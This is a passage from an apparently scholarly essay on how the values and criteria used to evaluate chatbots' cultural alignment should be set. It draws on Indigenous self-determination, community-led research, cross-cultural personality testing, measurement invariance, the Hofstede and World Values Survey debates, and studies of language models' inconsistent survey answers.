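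The argument also has a basis in international law. In 2007 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises their right to self-determination and their right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. The declaration is not a binding treaty and was not written with chatbots in mind. But if a people may decide how its schools teach its language, then arguably it, rather than a software company, should decide how a chatbot teaches that language to the same children. The claim is especially strong when a developer builds a system from the community's recordings or stories, which is why the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media insisted on keeping control of its speech data. It is weaker when a general chatbot answers a Londoner's question about a painter, because the Londoner also has an interest in the answer.

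Self-determination requires somebody who can exercise it, and many communities have no governing institutions. Deaf people in Britain have associations but no council that can accept or refuse a chatbot for all of them. The same is true of people who speak a regional dialect or belong to a scattered diaspora. Some groups lack institutions because a government suppressed them, and this damage should not release outsiders from the duty to ask, even if one concludes that other groups without institutions have only the rights of their individual members to decline to take part in a study or use a product. Tchir describes how Chief Shingwaukonse wanted a school in Ontario to bring Anishinaabe and European knowledge together. The residential schools that operated under the Shingwauk name from 1874 to 1970 became places of forced assimilation and of physical and sexual violence.

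The argument from authority probably weakens gradually as a group's institutions become less recognised. A people with recognised institutions can plausibly claim a veto over criteria that concern its own affairs. A group without them can still demand that developers consult its members and disclose whom they consulted. A veto would be harder to justify, because it would belong to whoever attended the consultation, and other members might disagree with them. Groups can also create a representative body for a particular project, and public health researchers have often helped them do so.

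### Community-led research in practice

In community-led research, the community decides what to study, how to study it and what happens to the results. The practice grew out of participatory action research, in which people investigate a problem of their own to change it. The Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals Borda developed it in the 1970s with peasants fighting for land. In the 1990s, public health researchers in North America adopted a related approach, community-based participatory research, in which universities and communities share decisions. Many projects that use this name are partnerships, and in some the university still makes most of the decisions.

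Control of a study depends largely on who chooses the question, who keeps the data, who interprets the results and who can stop the work. In ordinary academic research, the scientist does the first three, and a university ethics board can refuse permission, usually after she has chosen her question. Six Nations of the Grand River, a Haudenosaunee community in Ontario, runs its own ethics process and intervenes earlier. Its *SNGR Research Ethics Handbook* (2025) puts consultation before writing and requires applicants to try to engage thoroughly with community groups, who help inform the project's objectives and direction. Communities that want to set up their own rules can use *Considerations and Templates*, a guide from Canada's First Nations Centre that includes a model code of research ethics, a research agreement and a protocol for sharing data.

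The Kahnawake Schools Diabetes Prevention Project shows how these decisions work over time. In the 1980s, local doctors found a high rate of type 2 diabetes among adults in Kahnawake, a Mohawk community near Montreal. When they reported this to the community, its members wanted something done to protect the children, so the research question came partly from the people it concerned. In 1994 the community and university researchers began a three-year project, with a local advisory board and a comparison group in another community. They carried out 63 activities, including a school health curriculum and a new recreation path. At the start, 87% of families in Kahnawake's schools agreed to take part in the measurements, compared with 71% in the comparison schools.

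During the first year, the partners wrote a code of research ethics that made the community a full partner at every stage. No partner could veto a publication, but any partner who disagreed with its interpretation could add their own. The others then had to hold the publication back until both interpretations could appear together, provided that the dissenters didn't delay unduly. This protected the community from having scientists speak for it, and the scientists from censorship.

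McComber and Macaulay (2016), who worked on the project for many years, report that academics led the drafting of the 1995 code and the community led its revision between 2005 and 2007. Decisions now follow a three-part Mohawk model. Staff, the "well keepers," contribute Indigenous knowledge. Researchers, "across the fire," contribute scientific evidence and skill in evaluation. Advisory board members, the "fire keepers," review the recommendations and make the final decision, so they can stop a proposal that both the staff and the researchers support.

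Formal power and actual influence differed, at least in the early years. Cargo and colleagues (2003), in *Community governance of the Kahnawake Schools Diabetes Prevention Project*, surveyed the project's partners at 18 and 60 months. Both times, the partners saw the staff as the most influential group, even over the advisory board's own activities. The project counts its staff as part of the community, not the university, so this doesn't mean that academics were in charge. It suggests that people who work on something every day tend to gain more influence than those who attend meetings. In later surveys, which continued to 2004, partners increasingly saw the board as sharing ownership with the staff.

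Community leadership also did not guarantee success. The community had a say in what the project tried and how researchers reported it, but the eight-year results were disappointing. In 2005, Paradis and colleagues reported some early improvement in children's skinfold thickness, a measure of body fat, but none in body mass index, fitness or diet.

An AI company that worked this way would have to let the community decide what to test and whether to test at all, as well as how to word the rubric. The company might plan to test obituaries and learn that the community cared more about whether the chatbot gave accurate advice on housing. Time would also be a difficulty, because the Kahnawake partners took about a decade to move from an academic-led code to a community-led one, and AI companies often replace their models within months.

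### Decolonial and anthropological accounts of alignment

Much of the argument from authority entered AI research through *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac. They argued that colonial power relations survive in decisions about whose data companies collect, who labels it for low pay, and on whom they test new systems. One of their examples was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tested its methods on elections in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Britain and the United States. They wanted researchers at the centres of the industry to learn from people at its margins, who are usually the ones being taught.

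Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applied this critique to alignment in *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024). Colonial rulers changed the values of the people they governed, and Varshney argued that companies do something similar when they train a single moral outlook into a model for everyone. As an alternative, he drew on *viśeṣa-dharma*, a Hindu concept in which right and wrong depend on context. He proposed that companies open their models so that communities can adjust them, and that they include traditions of moral knowledge they currently exclude.

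The comparison with colonial rule is imperfect because most people can stop using a chatbot, though they have less choice once a school or welfare office adopts it. Open models also help some communities more than others, since retraining a model to follow a community's own criteria takes engineers and computers. A community without them would gain little beyond permission to retrain the model. Anyone else could retrain the same model too, including people who wanted it to insult that community.

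Anthropologists and their collaborators have more recently revived the argument from meaning. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, borrow Geertz's term "thick description", an account of what an act means as well as how it looks. A twitch and a wink involve the same movement of the eyelid, but only the wink is a message. Orlowski and colleagues want chatbots to give "thick outputs" that reflect such differences. They argue that cultural alignment requires a model to represent a specific cultural context, to be able to produce nuanced answers, and to have a way to anchor each answer in what the user's prompt implies. They infer that alignment belongs to individual interactions and not to models, so a score of 90% on a cultural test doesn't establish that a model is culturally aligned.

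Orlowski and colleagues propose involving social scientists and evaluating chatbots with ethnographic methods, including feedback from users of different backgrounds. This would probably produce better criteria than a quiz about landmarks, but it would leave outside experts in charge of the criteria. Someone can therefore accept everything Orlowski and colleagues argue about meaning without accepting that communities should set the criteria themselves.

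Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, goes further and calls for "redistributing interpretive sovereignty to affected communities." She does not consider anthropologists obvious candidates to do the interpreting, because they developed many of their influential concepts in the service of colonial administrations and made the mistakes she now sees in AI. Her main objection is to three assumptions behind current alignment work: that developers can infer values from behaviour and quantify them, that the resulting numbers capture what matters, and that a well-specified value is suitable to optimise for. For example, a system that maximised a measure of courage would produce recklessness, because courage does not mean taking as many risks as possible. Similarly, a person who chooses friends for their usefulness no longer has friends in the ordinary sense.

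This objection also applies to community-written criteria. If turning a value into a score distorts it, that happens whether an elder or an engineer writes the rubric. Schmer-Galunder proposes a change of direction but doesn't explain how a community with interpretive sovereignty would tell a developer what to build. Some communities might use that sovereignty to refuse scoring altogether. A community could ask that a chatbot not write about the community's recent dead and instead send people who ask to the family.

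## The case for combining outside and inside work

A community may want chatbots to refer questions about its recently dead members to their families. It still has to turn that wish into something a developer can test, and few communities have had reason to learn how. Developers know how to build tests, but not what this one should check. People who favour combining outside and inside work propose that outsiders supply a procedure or a provisional set of categories, and that the community supplies the content. Psychologists worked this way long before chatbots existed, so there is some evidence of what researchers find with this approach and what they lose.

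### Berry's sequence

Some cross-cultural psychologists study one culture closely, and others compare many. In 1989 Berry, in *Imposed Etics—Emics—Derived Etics*, argued that the two approaches could be integrated if researchers took them in order. Suppose a developer in London wants to compare chatbots that help people turn down invitations. Following Berry, she would proceed like this:

1. She starts with the criteria of her own culture. A good refusal thanks the host, says plainly that the sender isn't coming, and gives a reason.
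2. She applies these criteria to refusals in a second community. They are now an imposed etic, because she is using one culture's categories in another without knowing whether they fit.
3. She studies how people in the second community turn down invitations, using the distinctions they make themselves. There, a good refusal thanks the host, avoids a flat no, and offers to return the hospitality. This is an emic account.
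4. She compares it with the emic account of her own culture. Both include thanking the host, but they conflict over plainness, and each has one criterion that the other lacks.
5. She keeps the overlap, thanking the host, as a derived etic, and can use it to compare chatbots in both places. If nothing had overlapped, she would have had no basis for comparison.

She can repeat this with a third and fourth community. The overlap may shrink each time, and whatever enough communities still share may be universal. Unlike Pike, Berry returned to shared categories at the end, because he wanted to compare cultures. Researchers who translate a questionnaire and report the scores stop at the second step.

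In a later account, *Culture + Behaviour + Comparison = Cross-Cultural Psychology*, Berry (2016) instead tells researchers to begin with ethnographies and fieldwork, often alongside anthropologists or linguists, and only then to form hypotheses and adapt tests. The hypotheses often start from findings in other cultures, so the work still draws on outside ideas.

A derived etic, the overlap between communities' standards, can leave out too much to judge a chatbot by. If the developer scored refusals in the second community only on whether they thanked the host, a chatbot could get full marks while sending the flat no that people there dislike. She needs the overlap to compare communities and the full local list to serve one of them. Psychologists who build personality tests have dealt with this problem by keeping both the shared and the local standards.

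### Personality tests built from both sides

Psychologists who compare personality across countries mostly use the Big Five, a model with five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. They have translated Big Five tests into many languages and usually found roughly the same five traits, but these tests can't reveal additional traits because their questions only cover those five.

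In the 1990s, psychologists in Hong Kong and mainland China built the Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory to cover both universal and local traits. They collected descriptions of people from contemporary Chinese novels, proverbs, earlier research, and informal surveys of professionals and people in the street. From these they identified six traits that imported tests did not cover. *Ren qing* is the exchange of favours and affection according to unwritten rules. Face is a concern with gaining and keeping standing in front of others. Harmony includes inner contentment as well as avoiding conflict. The other three were thrift, attitudes to modernisation, and a habit of self-protective rationalisation named after Ah-Q, a character in a Chinese novel.

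These traits might have been the Big Five under other names. To test this, Cheung, Leung and colleagues, in *Indigenous Chinese Personality Constructs*, gave 279 students from Beijing and Guangzhou both the Chinese inventory and a 240-question Big Five test. They used factor analysis, which groups scales whose scores rise and fall together. If *ren qing* were simply agreeableness, it should have been grouped with the agreeableness scales.

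The analysis produced six groups. Four of them combined scales from both tests and matched neuroticism, conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion. The fifth contained *ren qing*, face, harmony and a few other Chinese scales, but none from the Big Five test. Cheung and colleagues named it Interpersonal Relatedness. The students' Big Five scores together accounted for 15% of the variation in *ren qing*, 14% in face and 30% in harmony. Some of the remaining variation is random error, as with any questionnaire, but the separate group suggests that much of it is not.

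The sixth group contained only Big Five scales, mostly for openness, such as interest in art and fantasy. The Chinese inventory had no equivalent scales. Cheung and colleagues thought that openness might matter less when Chinese people describe one another, but also that they might have overlooked it themselves. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the inventory in which one factor covers innovation and the value of change and diversity. This is probably the best evidence for combining outside and inside work, because each test exposed a gap in the other.

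Interpersonal Relatedness also appeared among 267 students of several ethnicities in Hawaii, so Western tests may have missed it in people who aren't Chinese. However, Hawaii has a large Asian population, and the result might not hold in a place without one, such as Finland.

South African and Dutch researchers relied more heavily on interviews. They asked speakers of eleven official languages to describe themselves and people they knew well, such as a grandparent or a least favourite teacher. *Validating Indigenous Versions of the South African Personality Inventory* (Hill, Hlahleni and Legodi, 2021) recounts how the researchers reduced more than 50,000 expressions to nine clusters, which statistical testing later reduced to six factors. Four resemble Big Five traits. The other two concern dealings with other people and overlap only partly with the Big Five. One covers guiding others, considering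 their feelings and keeping the peace, and the other covers quarrelling, arrogance and deceit. Saving face is prominent in the Chinese inventory but was not in South Africa. A developer who learned from the Chinese work that Western tests neglect relationships would still have had to ask South Africans which parts of relationships mattered to them.

### Deciding what to measure and how to measure it

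AI researchers can divide the work where Adcock and Collier separate systematisation from operationalisation. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this separation lets people with no technical training debate what a test measures, while engineers work out how to measure it. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) made an earlier version of the argument in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observing that AI researchers seem to go straight from a vague idea to a measurement instrument. When a definition exists only in a scoring script, someone who has never programmed can't easily object to it.

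A survey suggests that missing definitions are common. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) had annotators label 281 papers by the kind of AI behaviour sought in each, and the most frequent label was "underspecified". The annotators read only titles and abstracts, so some of the papers may have been clearer in the full text. But Dönmez and Falenska also read a selection more closely and found that many did not properly define whose values or judgments were meant.

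Wallach and colleagues explain the two steps using the example of a test that measures how much a chatbot demeans social groups. Systematisation begins with choosing the groups, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The researchers then need to define demeaning text in terms of something a reader can observe. They might use patterns identified in earlier research, such as likening a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The score is the number of times these patterns occur, so a reply with two animal comparisons and one disease comparison scores 3.

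None of this requires programming, and people in the groups concerned may well want to change it. A disabled person could object that the list leaves out pity, or that being likened to a disease is worse than being likened to an object and should count for more.

Operationalisation means finding and counting the patterns. The researchers choose whether linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers will read the replies. They write instructions for these readers, with examples and counterexamples, and run a pilot to find out where the readers disagree.

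In practice, the two steps affect each other. Wallach and colleagues note that cost and feasibility often lead researchers to revise the definition. If an engineer reports that no affordable method detects pity reliably, and the team drops pity from the definition, the engineer has helped decide what the test measures. Community members who took part only in the first discussion might never find out. To keep their say over the definition, they would have to take part in the revisions too.

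### Asking again for each system

A developer may have a good account of a community's values and still not know what its members want from her product. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) argue that people's values have to be understood in the context of a specific AI system. They cite research showing that marginalised communities sometimes had unexpected trust in medical AI, and that attitudes to military AI differed dramatically between countries. The same person might also want a language tutor to correct every mistake but not want a bereavement service to correct any. Bravansky and colleagues therefore want developers to ask which values matter for each system rather than take them from a general survey.

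They also argue that a model's apparent values depend on how people use it, and they tested this on GPT-4o. They took 72 survey questions with two possible answers and told the model to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. In one format, the model only picked an answer. In another, it gave its reasoning before picking. In the third, it wrote freely in ten situations, such as a radio interview, a newspaper editorial or a social media post, and a second model judged which answer each reply supported.

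Bravansky and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of real respondents in each country. For a question with two options, their similarity score amounts to one minus the gap between the two shares. If 70% of Japanese respondents chose the first option and the model chose it 40% of the time, the similarity would be 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The averages were:

| Country | Similarity, picks an option | Similarity, reasons first | Similarity, writes freely | Free replies with no classifiable side |
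|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

The three formats ranked in the same order in every country, but the differences were small and their confidence intervals overlap. The last column shows a larger difference. When GPT-4o wrote freely, about a third of its replies took no side that the second model could identify, compared with fewer than 2% when it picked an option. Bravansky and colleagues left these replies out of the similarity scores, so the 0.70 for the United States describes only the 71% of free replies that took a side. A developer who tested the model with multiple-choice questions would not have learned how often it avoids taking a side when it writes an editorial.

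The case study supports the claim about models better than the claim about people. Bravansky and colleagues did not ask anyone what they wanted from a particular system, so the claim about people rests on the earlier research they cite. They also acknowledge that they tested one model on one task.

If people want different things from different AI products, a developer with five products and a hundred communities would have to hold 500 consultations instead of 100. That makes a reusable procedure more attractive, because the developer could keep the method and ask for new content each time.

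### The procedure also comes from outside

A critic can object that the procedure is itself an outside framework, and that it already limits what people can say before anyone asks them about content. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) applied the split with three communities in Britain and India in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. They held hour-long online workshops in English and turned the results into yes-or-no criteria. In a similar workshop on obituaries, someone could easily contribute the criterion "does not name the dead". "Does not name him until his sister agrees" would be harder to include, because nobody can check it by reading the chatbot's reply. People who speak no English, or who would want to consult their elders before answering, might contribute nothing.

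The South African inventory shows how a procedure can lose something that people said. In the interviews, Black South Africans mentioned tradition and religion more often than White South Africans did, but the researchers covered both subjects with a single four-question scale. When Hill and colleagues tested the inventory in Tshivenda and Southern Sotho, they kept three of the four questions. On a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, the scale scored only 0.44 in one language and 0.36 in the other, so they removed it from further analysis. They suspected that the scale had too few questions and that tradition and religion were separate matters. They suggested adding questions, splitting the scale in two, or dropping it altogether. If the scale is dropped, poor questions will have caused the inventory to lose a subject that participants raised.

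The researchers had also brought outside ideas into the project earlier. They translated all the interviews into English before analysing them and relied partly on Western models of personality to group the results.

Defenders of the combined approach can reply that every way of asking affects the answers, including a village meeting at which the elders speak first. They can also point out that foreign methods do not fully determine the findings. The Chinese inventory consists of yes-or-no questions, and Cheung and colleagues analysed it with a standard method of Western personality research, but they still found a factor that the Big Five lacked.

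Communities can change the form as well. Sheppard and colleagues describe the psychologist Church's nine levels of adaptation, which range from using a foreign test as it stands or translating it literally to using a test whose ideas, questions and even answer formats can be local. The answer format matters because people differ in how they describe one another. Sheppard and colleagues cite research in which Black South Africans spoke more about specific behaviour and circumstances, such as caring for friends who are unwell, and used fewer trait words such as "outgoing" than White South Africans did. The South African inventory's questions describe behaviour, such as helping people live in peace, which probably suits these speakers better than a list of adjectives would.

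Even if this reply is right, a procedure can correct only the omissions it can record. Factor analysis can show that a trait is missing, but not that people object to having their character scored. The reply also does not settle who chooses the procedure. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they consulted participants without making them full collaborators, and that leaving out contested criteria risks repeating dominant views. They call for methods that give communities ownership of the important decisions about measurement.

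The combined position therefore needs part of the argument from authority. If outsiders set the form and the community may only fill it in, the outsiders still control much of the result. The community must be able to change or reject the form.

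## Whether outside questionnaires measure the same thing in every culture

A community that can reject an outsider's form needs a way to find out what is wrong with it. Psychologists have a fairly precise method for questionnaires, and the three positions first differ on what that method can establish. Defenders of outside frameworks need a score of 3 to mean the same thing in Jordan as in Finland. People who think that only insiders can set the criteria doubt that it does. People who would combine outside and inside criteria expect some questions to work in both countries and others to fail, and they want to test which ones work.

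### What makes two scores comparable

Measurement invariance is the condition that a questionnaire relates to the trait it measures in the same way in every group. Psychologists usually start from a simple model of how a person arrives at an answer:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is whatever the researcher wants to measure, such as trust in strangers. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose trait is zero, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread question.

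Suppose two groups both have an average trait level of 2 and a loading of 1, and the errors average out to zero. The intercept is 1.0 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, perhaps because people in the second group think it rude to give a low mark. The first group's average score is 1.0 + 1 × 2 = 3.0, and the second's is 1.5 + 1 × 2 = 3.5. A researcher who sees only the answers will wrongly report that the second group has more of the trait.

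Invariance comes in three levels, each stricter than the last. Configural invariance requires the same questions to reflect the same traits in every group. It fails if answers about prayer and about obeying one's parents are correlated in one country but uncorrelated in another.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Suppose a questionnaire on respect for the dead includes the statement "A death notice should name the person." The people who care most about honouring the dead might agree most strongly in London but disagree most strongly in a community that avoids naming the recently dead. The loading would then be positive in London and negative in that community, and a researcher who added this answer to a total score would lower the scores of the community's most respectful members.

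Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. Metric invariance lets a researcher compare relationships, such as whether trust rises with age as steeply in Jordan as in Finland, but comparing the average trust of Jordanians and Finns requires scalar invariance. A cultural map that places countries by their average answers therefore depends on scalar invariance, the strictest level.

To test for invariance, researchers first fit the model to all the groups at once, letting the loadings and intercepts differ between groups. They then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts too, and check at each step whether the model fits noticeably worse. The test needs several questions for each trait. If one group averages 3.0 on all four questions and another averages 3.5 on one and 3.0 on the rest, that one question probably has a different intercept, because a real difference in the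 trait would have raised all four averages. But if the second group averages 3.5 on all four, the test can't show whether the group has more of the trait or its members simply give higher marks.

Populations seem to use rating scales differently. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the midpoint of satisfaction scales, while Americans readily gave high scores. A chatbot that averages 3.4 in Japan and 4.1 in the United States might therefore please users in both countries equally. The paper adds that these habits also affect training, since developers use people's ratings to decide which answers to reward.

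Survey researchers sometimes correct for differences in how groups use a rating scale with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of an imaginary case that everyone rates. If one group gives the same shop assistant 3.0 for politeness and another gives 3.5, the researcher has some reason to subtract 0.5 from the second group's other ratings. The correction assumes that both groups understand the description in the same way, which is doubtful if the assistant looks customers in the eye and only one group finds that rude.

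### The survey that Chinese scholars wrote

Like the translated Big Five tests, an invariance test cannot reveal questions that nobody thought to include. Hofstede and the psychologist Michael Bond considered this problem in the early 1980s. Bond had collected students' answers to an American list of values in nine countries. When he analysed them by country, as Hofstede suggested, he found four dimensions, each of which correlated with one of Hofstede's. They were pleased, but Hofstede (2019) recalled that they also wondered how far the match reflected their "similar Western researchers' minds".

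Bond tested this by writing a new survey with Chinese colleagues, in which people rated how important each of 40 values was to them. Local researchers gave it to university students in 22 countries, or 23 by Hofstede's later count. Bond's team averaged the answers by country, as Hofstede had, and published the results in 1987 under the name Chinese Culture Connection.

They again found four dimensions. Three of them correlated with Hofstede's power distance, individualism and masculinity. None correlated with uncertainty avoidance, his measure of how uncomfortable people are with ambiguous situations. The fourth, which Bond called Confucian work dynamism, was unrelated to anything in Hofstede's model. Its correlation with countries' economic growth between 1965 and 1984 was 0.70, so the two shared about half their variation (0.70² = 0.49). Hofstede renamed this dimension long-term orientation.

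Three dimensions reappeared when people from another tradition wrote the questions, which would be surprising if those dimensions were only a projection of Western ideas. But Hofstede also concluded that the researchers' own culture had clearly affected what they found. His IBM survey had missed long-term orientation, and the Chinese survey had missed uncertainty avoidance, because neither included the relevant questions. He thought long-term orientation was as important as the other four dimensions for understanding how the countries differed, but no reanalysis of the IBM answers could have revealed it.

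The study was small given how heavily others have relied on it. With 40 questions and only 22 countries, a pattern in the averages could fairly easily arise by chance, and students are not typical of their countries. Chinese authorship also did not ensure that the survey measured the same thing in every culture. Psychologists later gave it to 331 people in Taiwan, 813 German speakers and 404 people who answered in English. They tested three earlier proposals for how its questions group together, and none fitted any of the samples, including the Taiwanese one. This does not overturn the 1987 result, because Bond's team had analysed countries rather than individuals, but it suggests that insiders have to check their questionnaires as carefully as outsiders do.

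Long-term orientation can also be measured with a questionnaire of Western origin, the World Values Survey, which grew out of a survey of six European countries. In *Hofstede's Fifth Dimension*, Minkov and Hofstede (2012) chose ten of its questions that seemed to capture the dimension and analysed the answers from 38 countries. The questions formed two groups, one of which correlated strongly with the original dimension. But Minkov and Hofstede knew which questions to pick because they already knew of the dimension from the Chinese survey.

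### Hofstede and his critics

In 2002, the management scholar Brendan McSweeney attacked Hofstede's whole approach, calling it a triumph of faith and a failure of analysis in the title of his article. He denied that answers to a company questionnaire could reveal a national culture or that IBM employees could represent their nations. He also accused Hofstede of treating national culture as the only cause of how people in a country behave.

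Hofstede (2002) replied in *Dimensions do not exist* that to measure differences between countries he needed samples that were alike in everything except nationality, not samples of typical citizens, and that IBM's staff nearly met this requirement. He had also given some of the same questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries who attended his courses at a Swiss business school. None worked for IBM and all answered in English, but the main differences between countries reappeared. This is good evidence that neither IBM nor the translations had caused these differences.

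His main defence was that the country scores correlated with other data, such as national wealth, income inequality and the share of their budgets that rich countries spent on aid. He counted about 90 significant correlations in 1980 and more than 400 by 2001. He agreed that nations were not the best units for studying culture, but said they were usually the only ones available. He also described his dimensions as constructs that did not exist in any absolute sense. He said they were useful as long as they helped explain and predict behaviour, and that researchers should drop them when they stopped doing so.

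Some of Hofstede's dimensions may not meet that standard. He acknowledged in the same reply that replications usually confirmed most of them, but that different replications confirmed different ones. *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (Minkov and Kaasa, 2021) used work-related questions, as Hofstede had, with large samples from many nations. It found individualism again, but not uncertainty avoidance or masculinity. Minkov and Kaasa blame the logic of those two dimensions, not their data. If they are right, the Chinese survey may have missed uncertainty avoidance because the dimension doesn't exist, and not, as Hofstede argued, because nobody had asked the right questions. The result for masculinity is harder to explain, since the Chinese survey had appeared to confirm that dimension.

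In *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), McSweeney stressed how little nationality reveals about a person. Gerhart and Fang recalculated Hofstede's data and found that nationality explains roughly 2 to 4% of individual differences in values. Hofstede's own figure was 4.2%. At 4.2%, if scores follow a normal distribution, a random person from one country would outscore a random person from another only about 62% of the time, even if the first country's average were higher by two standard deviations of the country averages, which is a wide gap. This is an objection to a chatbot advising a user to disagree openly with her boss because she is Dutch, but not to comparing nations on Hofstede's dimensions, which describe national averages.

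### The dispute over the World Values Survey

AI researchers now use the Inglehart-Welzel map at least as readily as Hofstede's dimensions, and it raises the same problem. The map applies a single set of weights to everyone's answers, which assumes that each question relates to the underlying values in the same way everywhere. In 2016 the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested this assumption for Inglehart and Welzel's value scales. They found that answers to the questions correlated as the theory predicted mainly in a few rich democracies, and they concluded that scores from many other countries were not comparable.

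Welzel, Inglehart and two colleagues answered such criticism in 2021. They argued that a questionnaire can fail an invariance test for purely arithmetical reasons, even if everyone understands the questions the same way. Suppose a survey asks whether abortion and homosexuality are acceptable, yes or no. In one country half the people accept each, so the two answers can correlate perfectly. In another, half accept abortion but only 5% accept homosexuality. Even if all of that 5% also accept abortion, the correlation cannot exceed 0.23. The loadings will differ between the two countries because so few people in the second accept homosexuality, and this is not evidence that people there understood the questions differently.

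Welzel and colleagues also argued that the scales work because countries' scores are related to other national measures as the theory predicts, whether or not the questions pass the test. They compared a value scale to an index whose parts need not move together. Bread and rent prices, for example, can rise independently and still both belong in a cost-of-living measure.

Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied in 2022 that statistical methods for answers with a few fixed options can deal with much of the arithmetical problem, and that checking a scale against other national measures already assumes its scores are comparable. That objection to checking seems right. Suppose five countries have true scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their scores for democracy are also 1 to 5. A different intercept raises the third country's measured score to 4.5. The correlation with democracy falls only from 1.00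 to 0.92, but the third country now ranks above the fourth. Many of Hofstede's 400 correlations would likewise change little if a different intercept put countries in the wrong order.

How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the scores. Welzel and colleagues' argument helps a political scientist who asks whether tolerant societies tend to be democratic far more than it helps a developer who adjusts a chatbot until it matches Jordan's position on the map. The political scientist can accept a few misplaced countries, but if Jordan is one of them, the developer will be aiming at the wrong point.

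### When the respondent is a language model

Researchers who give these surveys to language models have to ask whether a model has any settled position to measure, as well as whether Jordanians and Finns answer in comparable ways. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral on 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had already answered.

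Each question had four options, and Khan and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about the shift a model would produce by moving its answer one option in the same direction on a third of the questions. They then changed only the presentation, either listing the options in the opposite order or having the model reply with the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, which means that the intercept in the formula depended on the layout of the question.

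*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) also found that reordering the options in the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire led models to answer inconsistently. Neither result shows that models are less consistent than people. Khan and colleagues compared the models' shifts with the differences between countries, not with how much reversing the options would shift people's answers. But their comparison is the relevant one for a developer who wants to say which country a model resembles.

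Khan and colleagues also set up a hiring task to see whether models were steadier in their decisions than in their stated opinions. GPT-4o rewrote applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models then rated the letters. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.770 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on power distance. Changing the model's role from hiring manager to applicant or career coach also had a large effect on some dimensions and little on others. These shifts are weaker evidence of instability than those from the reversed options, because a person who gives reasons first may sensibly change her mind, and an applicant may value different things from a manager.

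Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from particular countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. Software that used examples of human answers to search for a better prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. Even then, a country's answers were on average closer to another country's than to those of a model told to imitate it. Averaging may explain some of the gap, because a country's average can fall between two options, while a model usually has to pick one. The result still seems at odds with Tao and colleagues' finding that naming the country brought GPT-4o closer to most countries on the map. But errors on separate questions can cancel out in the map's two scores, whereas Khan and colleagues compared the answers question by question.

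Other researchers had claimed that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others, after making it choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with a four-point scale that had no neutral option, and again found a ranking. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

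A critic of outside questionnaires could reasonably say that the format created this finding, but the forced answers may still be meaningful. A person who says she has no preference between equally qualified men and women may still pick men more often when she has to hire someone. An AI system that allocates ambulances also has to choose and cannot answer "No preference". Questions with and without that option probably measure different things, and a developer has to decide which format is closer to how the system will be used.

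### Six faults in cultural benchmarks

Many tests of cultural competence use questions about food and holidays, have models judge whether behaviour is acceptable, or check for stereotypes, rather than using value surveys. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 such benchmarks from the standpoint of anthropology and identified six recurring faults. The counts below come from their classification, which lists 21 benchmarks although they describe it as covering 20.

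| Fault | What goes wrong | Benchmarks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Material from Reddit, X or Wikipedia over-represents Western, urban and male users | 20 |
| Annotators as representatives | A few people's labels stand for a whole culture | 16 |
| Moral simplification | Moral judgments become ratings or yes-or-no answers | 7 |
| Nation as culture | Each country counts as one culture | 6 |
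| Assumed consensus | The majority's answer counts as the correct one | 6 |
| Missing context | Questions leave out the history and circumstances behind a norm | 4 |

Some of these faults lead directly to wrong scores. Suppose 55% of a community's members think it acceptable to refuse a second helping and 45% do not. A benchmark that treats the majority view as correct will mark a chatbot wrong for agreeing with nearly half the community, and will reward one that never mentions the disagreement. Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday moral judgments, includes explanations that show why people differed, but AlKhamissi and colleagues object that its makers still trained models on the most common answers. They also criticise SeaExam, a test for Southeast Asia, for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label.

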